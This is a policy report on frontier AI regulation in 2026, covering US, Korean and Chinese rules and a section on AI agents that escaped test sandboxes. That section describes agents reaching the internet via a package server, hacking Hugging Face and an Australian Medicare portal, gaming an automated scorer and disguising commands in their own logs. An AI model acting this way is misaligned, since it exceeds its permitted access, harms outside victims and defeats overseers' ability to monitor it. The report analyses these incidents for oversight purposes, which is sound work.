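At the White House on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate accord on how companies govern themselves. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord adds outside auditing to what companies promised the White House in 2023.

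The accord is voluntary, so nobody can fine a company for failing to appoint an auditor. It could still lead to audits before Illinois requires them in 2028. But if each company decides what its auditor examines and whether to publish the findings, the public will have trouble telling a serious audit from a formality.

### The proposals before Congress

Congress has several binding alternatives before it. In the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Another draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combines transparency duties, independent audits and security testing with provisions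 that would override state laws.

OpenAI published a policy blueprint in June, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* discusses. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) outlines. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on 7 October, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

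| | Anthropic's draft | OpenAI's blueprint | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Developers of the most capable frontier models | Developers of AI that could cause catastrophic harm |
| Who tests | The developer, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Government and independent experts |
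| Whether anyone can block a release | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | No | Independent auditors must first verify that the developer meets federal safeguards |
| State laws | Overrides those on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Overrides those on the same frontier risks | No override among its six main areas |

The entry on who Anthropic's draft covers comes from the policy framework the company published in June. The spending test would close the gap that California and New York left for start-ups with a lot of investment but little revenue. The June framework also used a lower computing threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*.

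OpenAI's blueprint would make federal testing compulsory, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards. If CAISI found that a model gave novices serious help with a biological weapon, the company could apparently still release the model. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, saw an advantage in mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency, because secret testing could turn into a licensing system that nobody voted for. That worry is reasonable, but a power to block releases can have published limits and a right of appeal.

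### From a finding to a court order

Anthropic's draft allows the government to block a model, but only through a narrow process. For example, a registered evaluator, paid by the developer, might find that a model due for release the following week can help someone build a biological weapon and that its filters don't work. If the evaluator decides that this is an "imminent enumerated risk", it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

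Commerce officials agree, but they can't stop the release themselves. They must ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could halt its development, deployment or internal use. The government's case would have to meet three conditions:

- the danger is foreseeable and imminent
- it could kill or severely injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage
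- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control

Imminence would probably be the hardest to prove. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on evidence that the model could break into well-protected software under supervision. Officials would have needed to show that someone was likely to use this ability soon, on a huge scale, despite OpenAI's safeguards. But OpenAI's framework requires a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards, so a company's own policy could require it to pause long before a judge could order it to.

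Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents the leading labs have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials could still use the power, because a judge would consider what a model might do next. But an incident like the Hugging Face breach would help them only as evidence that something far worse was about to happen.

The draft also lists fewer dangers than Anthropic's June framework, which included automated research that could speed up other risks. In November Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for automated research. Under its draft, the government couldn't ask a judge to suspend a model for that reason alone.

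Anthropic has good reasons to want a judge involved. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. Officials who dislike a company shouldn't be able to shut down its main business on their own authority. The draft would apparently prevent a repeat of the June order.

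The delay is harder to justify, because the more imminent a danger is, the less time there is to persuade a judge. The experts who advised Newsom would let California officials order an immediate shutdown, which the developer could then challenge in court. This is better in an emergency, provided the hearing follows quickly. Federal judges can issue emergency orders within a day or so, which would reduce the difference, but they would need to understand the technical evidence in that time.

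Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would give officials a larger role, with government hazard levels and examiners stationed at companies. Both address weaknesses in the Anthropic draft. Hazard levels could give officials grounds to act before a catastrophe is imminent. Resident examiners could notice a dangerous model during training or internal use that an evaluator who visits periodically might miss.

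### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of a single federal rule say that a patchwork of state laws slows companies down and makes the United States less competitive. Altman has made this argument, and a draft of Trump's executive order on state AI laws used similar language, according to *Trump renews effort to block states from regulating AI* (Duffy, 2025). The draft also directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws in court. There is also a practical argument for a federal rule, because federal agencies have classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that the New York and Illinois governments don't.

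The burden of complying with different state laws on frontier safety is easy to exaggerate. California, New York and Illinois use much the same framework, and DLA Piper describes their laws as an emerging de facto national standard. A developer can mostly satisfy all three by following the strictest version of each rule. New York also reduces some duplicate reporting. DIGIT can approve a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then only has to send New York copies of its reports.

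Opponents worry that Congress would remove the state rules without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a larger bill. Members of both parties objected to the ban. When Trump revived the idea in November, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called it "federal government overreach" and a subsidy to big technology companies.

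Dario Amodei had also opposed the ten-year ban. He wrote that without a federal plan it would produce "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. In June 2026 Anthropic still held that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law".

Anthropic's draft bill should have to meet that standard. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incidents. Disclosure and incident reporting are central to all three state laws, and the outside audit is Illinois's main addition. Anthropic's June framework gave developers 15 days to report a major incident, so if the final bill kept that deadline, it would replace New York's 72-hour limit. In return, the bill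 would require outside evaluation of models, which none of the three states requires, and give the federal government limited power to stop a release.

The exchange could be worthwhile, but Congress doesn't need to weaken the state requirements to create a national rule. It could adopt New York's deadline and Illinois's audit, and add federal testing. A law that set these as a minimum would also let states go further if federal enforcement was poor.

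### Where this stood in December 2026

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law when it left for the midterm elections. In late November, Crowell & Moring wrote that the incoming majorities were promising federal action on AI, but any bill would still have to settle who can stop a model's release and how it would affect state law.

The states are therefore ahead of the federal government for now. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register in New York, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents applies from that day. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises them to work out which category they fall into and prepare incident procedures before then. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but sources disagree about how much of it will apply at first. NYU Stern says the framework duties, like the audits, begin only in 2028, while The Paypers expects developers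 to face overlapping transparency and reporting duties in both states from the start of 2027.

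## South Korea and China

South Korea has had a law on frontier AI since 22 January 2026, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California and New York. But when the law took effect, the government believed that no model in the world met its conditions. China has regulated AI for longer. Its binding rules mostly concern the content that models produce, while its documents on dangerous capabilities are voluntary or advisory.

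### What the Korean law requires

South Korea's duties for developers of the most capable AI models are in Article 32 of its AI Basic Act. Whether they apply depends first on the computing power used in training, with a threshold the government set by decree. The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which depend on where people use a system. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists uses such as medical devices, nuclear facilities and loan decisions.

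A developer covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister (김, 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*). The ministry's draft of the detailed rules defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. This definition names no specific dangers, so a Korean developer would have more freedom to decide what to test than one following Europe's Code, which names four dangers that every developer must consider. Article 32 also sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop.

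Korea's law took effect three weeks after California's. The EU's duties had applied since August 2025, although nobody could enforce them yet. Officials nonetheless described Korea's duties as a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

### Three conditions and no models

A system has to meet all three of these conditions before Article 32 applies:

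- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights

In January 2026 the South Korean government thought that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all the criteria. The compute threshold alone probably doesn't explain this, because OpenAI wrote a safety framework to comply with California's law, which covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the same threshold. OpenAI's best models presumably also use the most advanced technology, so that criterion probably doesn't explain it either.

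The third condition remains, and it is nearly circular because the ministry has to decide that a system could do serious and widespread harm before it can make the developer assess whether it could. California avoids this problem because compute alone brings a developer under its law. In the EU, passing the threshold creates a presumption that the developer has to rebut. If the Korean ministry still holds its January view, it now has to explain why a model that OpenAI rates Critical for cyberattacks couldn't seriously affect anyone's safety.

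South Korean developers are probably well below the threshold. In August 2026 the best model from a state-backed programme ranked about sixth in the world among models with public weights, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. The government provided about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of the year. If one team ran them all for six months at 40% of a peak speed of roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would complete about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the threshold. Teams may have other chips, but they would need many more to reach it.

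The safety duties therefore matter mainly for foreign companies. The Act requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in Korea, and OpenAI and Google both meet the criteria, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The ministry can contact these representatives but has little power to penalize the companies. It can fine a company only for ignoring an order to correct a violation, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's.

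Even those fines are on hold, because the government promised a grace period of at least a year, without investigations or penalties, and may extend it. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, notes an exception for serious harm such as loss of life. The IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the ministry narrowed the law to cover as few companies as possible, partly by choosing a compute threshold ten times the EU's.

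So far, companies have mostly asked about other parts of the Act. Of 461 online queries to the government's help desk by September 2026, 212 concerned transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). The science ministry's 2027 budget includes more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure but less than 30 billion won for safety and trust (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*).

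### A 24-hour deadline in draft

The ministry's draft rules on incidents, which were out for comment in August 2026, are much stricter than the rest of the regime. A developer would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it. Within 7 days of that report it would have to describe its first response, and within 15 days the cause, the damage, how it removed the remaining risk and how it would prevent a repeat. New York allows 72 hours for a first report, and Europe's Code allows developers to file the final report up to 60 days after an incident is resolved.

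The draft also covers more kinds of incident than California's law does. An incident would include any AI failure that actually harms someone's fundamental rights, which in Korea include privacy and property. An agent that broke into a company and exposed customers' data might therefore qualify even if nobody was injured.

BSA (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that this is too vague. It argues that a company might have to report an inaccurate answer, and that developers might look for fewer risks so they have fewer to report. It wants to limit reports to death, serious injury and major property damage. A group has been reviewing the whole Act since March, and BSA also wants the ministry to wait until that group has finished.

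BSA has a point about the definition, since a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. Its other main proposal, to start the duty to report only when a company has confirmed an incident, is worse because it would reward slow investigations. New York's law avoids this problem.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, presented in June 2026) reports that none of the three had published the safety framework it promised. Part of the paper's evidence is METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks, which includes the Korean company Naver but no Chinese developer. Five other signatories, including Korea's Samsung, had not published one by December 2025 either, so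 the failure isn't limited to Chinese companies.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed separate domestic safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red-teaming. An update in July 2025, which five more companies signed, added a promise to strengthen assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". This may refer to weapons, but the wording is unclear. The passages that Zhang and colleagues quote contain no threshold at which a company would hold a model back.

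That same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is much closer to a Western safety framework. It sets two levels for each danger. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger protections and more oversight, and a "red line" marks an unacceptable risk that can lead to limits on development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. Testers check for this with question sets on dangerous biology and laboratory work.

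The laboratory then used these lines to test recent models in seven areas, including hacking, deception and self-replication. In its first round, in July 2025, it found no model over a red line, but it could not rule out that most were over the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic and OpenAI reached similar conclusions about their own models that summer. Both companies had promised to act on such a result, whereas the Shanghai framework is a template that other developers are free to ignore.

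### Binding rules on content, advice on catastrophe

The Chinese state has its own rules, standards and guidance. The table sorts the main documents that Zhang and colleagues describe, along with the two voluntary ones.

| Document | Force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Content, discrimination, individual rights |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025 | Binding | Network security, with new general language on AI risks |
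| Basic security requirements, GB/T 45654 (2025) | Recommended standard | 31 risks in content, fairness, rights and reliability |
| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | Guidance | Security incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated 2025) | Guidance | A wide range, including weapons and loss of control |
| Industry commitments (2024, updated 2025) | Voluntary | General safety testing; misuse "in frontier fields" |
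| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework (2025) | Voluntary | Dangerous capabilities |

Under the Interim Measures, a company must register a model and pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. California and New York have no review before release that a company can fail. But the company has to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A politically careful model could meet all of these requirements and still give excellent advice on growing a pathogen.

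Chinese regulations also require incident reports, though again mainly for content and security problems. The emergency guidelines go further, sorting incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and recommending automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The governance framework, from a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team, is not legally binding. It covers loss of human control, misuse of open-source models, and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

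### Hidden tests or thin ones

Chinese developers may be testing for severe risks and telling the government rather than the public. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-linked research institute, evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and reported in November 2025 that two were high-risk. It was concerned partly about how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. The government also seems to take the subject seriously, since its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

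There is better evidence that Chinese developers' testing is limited. Concordia surveyed thirteen of them and found that only three had published results of risk evaluations. Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents, which found that Chinese labs acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them.

A company's silence doesn't prove that it did nothing, as the scoring of the White House pledges showed. The published rules are more informative. If officials routinely received tests for biological weapons in private, the registration requirements or the detailed technical standard would probably mention them, but neither does. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend that China start requiring such evaluations. The state evidently does some of its own testing for hacking.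 There is probably little testing for biological weapons and loss of control, although secret tests can't be ruled out.

### Models that nobody can recall

Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and MLex (2025) describes 01.AI as a specialist in open-source models. Publishing weights makes secrecy about test results less of a problem, because outsiders can download the models and test them without permission. Britain's AI Security Institute can't do that with a closed model, and it lost access to American models for several weeks in 2026. But outside testers get published weights only when everyone else does, so they may discover a dangerous ability too late for the developer to withhold the model.

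Suppose someone finds a way, three months after release, to make a model write working attacks on hospital networks. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can search its logs for earlier victims, close accounts and add a filter the same day. If the weights are public, the developer can take these steps only for customers of its own hosted version. It can also publish a corrected model, but attackers will keep the old one. Refusal training is part of the weights, though users can train it away. Filters and identity checks are separate systems, so the download doesn't include them.

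Monitoring fails in the same way, because the developer never sees the requests sent to copies on other people's machines. The developer may learn of an attack from news reports.

Most of the emergency measures that Zhang and colleagues propose for companies, such as watching for suspicious requests and cutting off access, work only if the developer hosts the model. They also suggest that companies renting out computing power watch for models copying themselves and cut off the hardware if necessary. That could work against a large model in a commercial data centre, but not if someone owns enough chips to run it themselves.

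Governments can still restrict users. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators limited its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security concerns. They could do this quickly because those organisations answer to the state, unlike a criminal who has downloaded a model.

A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to do nearly all its measuring and limiting before release. It should test a version with the refusals trained out, since people who want to misuse the model will make one, and leave a wider margin below its thresholds to allow for tools that don't exist yet. It could also offer the model as a hosted service for a few months first, while it can still withdraw access.

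Korea's draft rules instead make whoever modifies a model responsible. They count all computing related to training, including fine-tuning, though a company may exclude any that didn't materially improve performance. If a developer published a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another company added 1.5 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ would pass the threshold. If the modified model also met the other two conditions, the second company would have every duty in Article 32, including assessing risks from training it never saw, and the original developer would have none.

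BSA reasonably calls this unfair and wants to limit the second company's duty to the risks from its own changes. But under that limit, nobody would have to assess the original model, which accounts for most of the training and probably most of the danger. It would be better to make the original developer hand over its test results and training records when it publishes the weights, because it can do little else about how people use them after that.

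## Unauthorised actions by AI agents during testing in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, although nobody had asked them to. Agents are models that use tools to work through a task with little supervision. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, but a developer should be able to control an unreleased model on its own computers, and both companies failed to do so. These cases were the first serious test of developers' duties to monitor, contain and report.

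### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had solved, and some of those may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and used the same server to reach the internet. Some then looked on Hugging Face for help with the test. The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

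| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test probe OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the package server | Incident responders, who take it offline and rebuild it |
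| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume; agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source | – |
| 19 July | Agents gain full control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely source and tells Hugging Face | – |
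| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | – |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | – |

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company detected the intrusion with its AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu.

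OpenAI discovered its own role partly by chance. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*), and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Until then, the two companies had been separately investigating different parts of the same attack.

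### Why the monitoring didn't stop it

As one of its two kinds of monitoring, OpenAI monitored its research network with ordinary security tools, which worked reasonably well. On 27 June the tools flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

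A week later the server failed, and on 5 July responders found that agents had taken it over. The responders fixed the flaws they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. An internal team had seen such messages in May, and so had the responders in June, but the information needed to keep the tests switched off didn't reach the people who could make that decision.

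The second kind of monitoring uses AI to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI ran it on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI has since concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

That claim is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, and an alert only helps if someone acts on it. Staff let the test run after the June alert, which came two weeks before the attack.

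OpenAI had a good reason to remove refusals and filters for the test, but no good reason to leave out monitoring, because monitoring wouldn't have lowered the scores. A developer that removes a dangerous model's other safeguards needs to monitor it more closely than the models its customers use.

Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym tests on 19 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July it found one more version still running. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt tests across the whole company.

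### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

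The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many already had the answers they needed but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them. A few of the agents active on the board during the attack refused to take part, but most joined in quickly, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

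The most worrying finding for monitoring is that agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records examined, an agent had made one command look like another. These trials were small and easy to spot, and the investigators did not see agents alter the original logs. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But the same methods could fool a monitor that reads these records, so developers should keep a copy that agents can't reach.

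The investigators were independent and took no payment, but their investigation was narrow. OpenAI limited it almost entirely to 7–13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the report. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the investigators wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

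The public therefore has good independent evidence about what the agents did, but relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of why nobody stopped them. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, and could take weeks or months.

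### The Medicare case

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role on the day it made the connection. It was much slower with the Australian government.

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way in. It read internal files and non-public statistics, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

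OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing old test records after the Hugging Face attack. Documents released by the Australian government show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*). On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.

This was 84 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But Services Australia needed to know about the security hole in its website before OpenAI had a complete account of how its agent had used it.

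The Australian government handled the warning badly too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email and five days to confirm the flaw and take the website offline. A briefing note for the minister described the incident as low impact, with no regulatory implications. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September. A Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

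Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Sending the email counts in OpenAI's favour, but the victim had to rely on the developer's honesty to learn of the breach.

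There is some evidence that OpenAI has improved. It told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, because it now monitors tests as they happen, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

### Other incidents

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in their tests. The company knew about this for weeks but discussed it publicly only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI then said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

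In mid-September OpenAI announced its own standard, under which it would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. This is an improvement, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, and a decision of that kind caused the Medicare delay.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. The tests dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. In one case, malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. It later told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no case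 like the Medicare one.

The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in its own testing, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, so even a much lower rate would produce more incidents than staff could follow without automated monitoring.

### Whether the law required a report

The Medicare case was reported too late to meet any reporting period that legislators have adopted or proposed. In this table, each period starts on 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI could have learned of the breach.

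| Rule | Time allowed | Report due | How late OpenAI's email was |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's draft rules | 24 hours | 13 August | 28 days |
| New York's law, from 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days |
| Europe's Code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 24 days |
| California's law | 15 days | 27 August | 14 days |

But probably none of these rules required OpenAI to report it. The Korean rules were still a draft, and New York's law wasn't yet in force. California's covers only death, injury, catastrophic harm and some cases of a model deceiving its developer, none of which applies to an agent that got around a block on somebody else's website. The European rules would be hard to apply to an unreleased agent that broke into an Australian server. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was at their own discretion, according to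 CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack on time. OpenAI met any deadline that started on 20 July, when it linked the attack to its agents. However, it had already found on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its own servers. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach under Europe's Code, which OpenAI had signed, the first report was due by 10 July, the day before the attack began. OpenAI could object that an internal server failure wasn't serious enough, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules. Still, a report by 10 July might have led someone to ask why the tests had resumed.

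In California, the dispute is over whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The outside investigation found evidence for both sides. OpenAI could point out that the agents nearly always aimed their tricks at an automated scorer rather than at people. A prosecutor could reply that the scorer belonged to OpenAI and that the agents also evaded the company's controls on internet access. Legislators could settle this more simply by requiring developers to report any agent that gets into an outside system without permission, whether or not it deceived anyone.

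Many duties start only when a developer releases a model, so they do not cover earlier testing. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said was never intended for release. It would therefore never have needed a model report in California or a Model Report to Europe's AI Office. California requires summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, but OpenAI began the relevant training runs in May and June, so a summary could easily have arrived after the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, but if it was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the whole incident was research before release.

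Shorter reporting deadlines would solve only part of the problem. In the Medicare case, 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed anything, and every deadline in the table starts only when the developer learns of the incident. Legislators would also need to require monitoring during tests, as OpenAI asked California to do in August. The law should separately require developers to warn the victim, because the reports go to regulators but the victim is the one who can fix the vulnerability.

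### Pauses and promises

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies accepted these interruptions without a regulator's order, but they paused after the damage had occurred, and each decided for itself when to resume.

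On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had to stop work for the second time within a month. It ended that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI responded much faster than in June, when staff had let a more serious case continue. But the incident showed that agents could still get past the company's restrictions after weeks of work on them.

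OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. It is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. On 27 June, such rules would have helped more than another detector. The weak point is that the monitoring relies on written reasoning, which the company has found less revealing in Astra than in Sol.

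Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges are voluntary. If such evaluators had been inside OpenAI in June, they could have asked why a test continued after an alert. OpenAI excluded that question from the August investigation, so the evaluators' value will depend on whether they can choose what to examine.

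Governments have opened inquiries but imposed few new duties so far. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. California's lawsuit and the European Commission's questions to both companies were still unresolved at the start of December.

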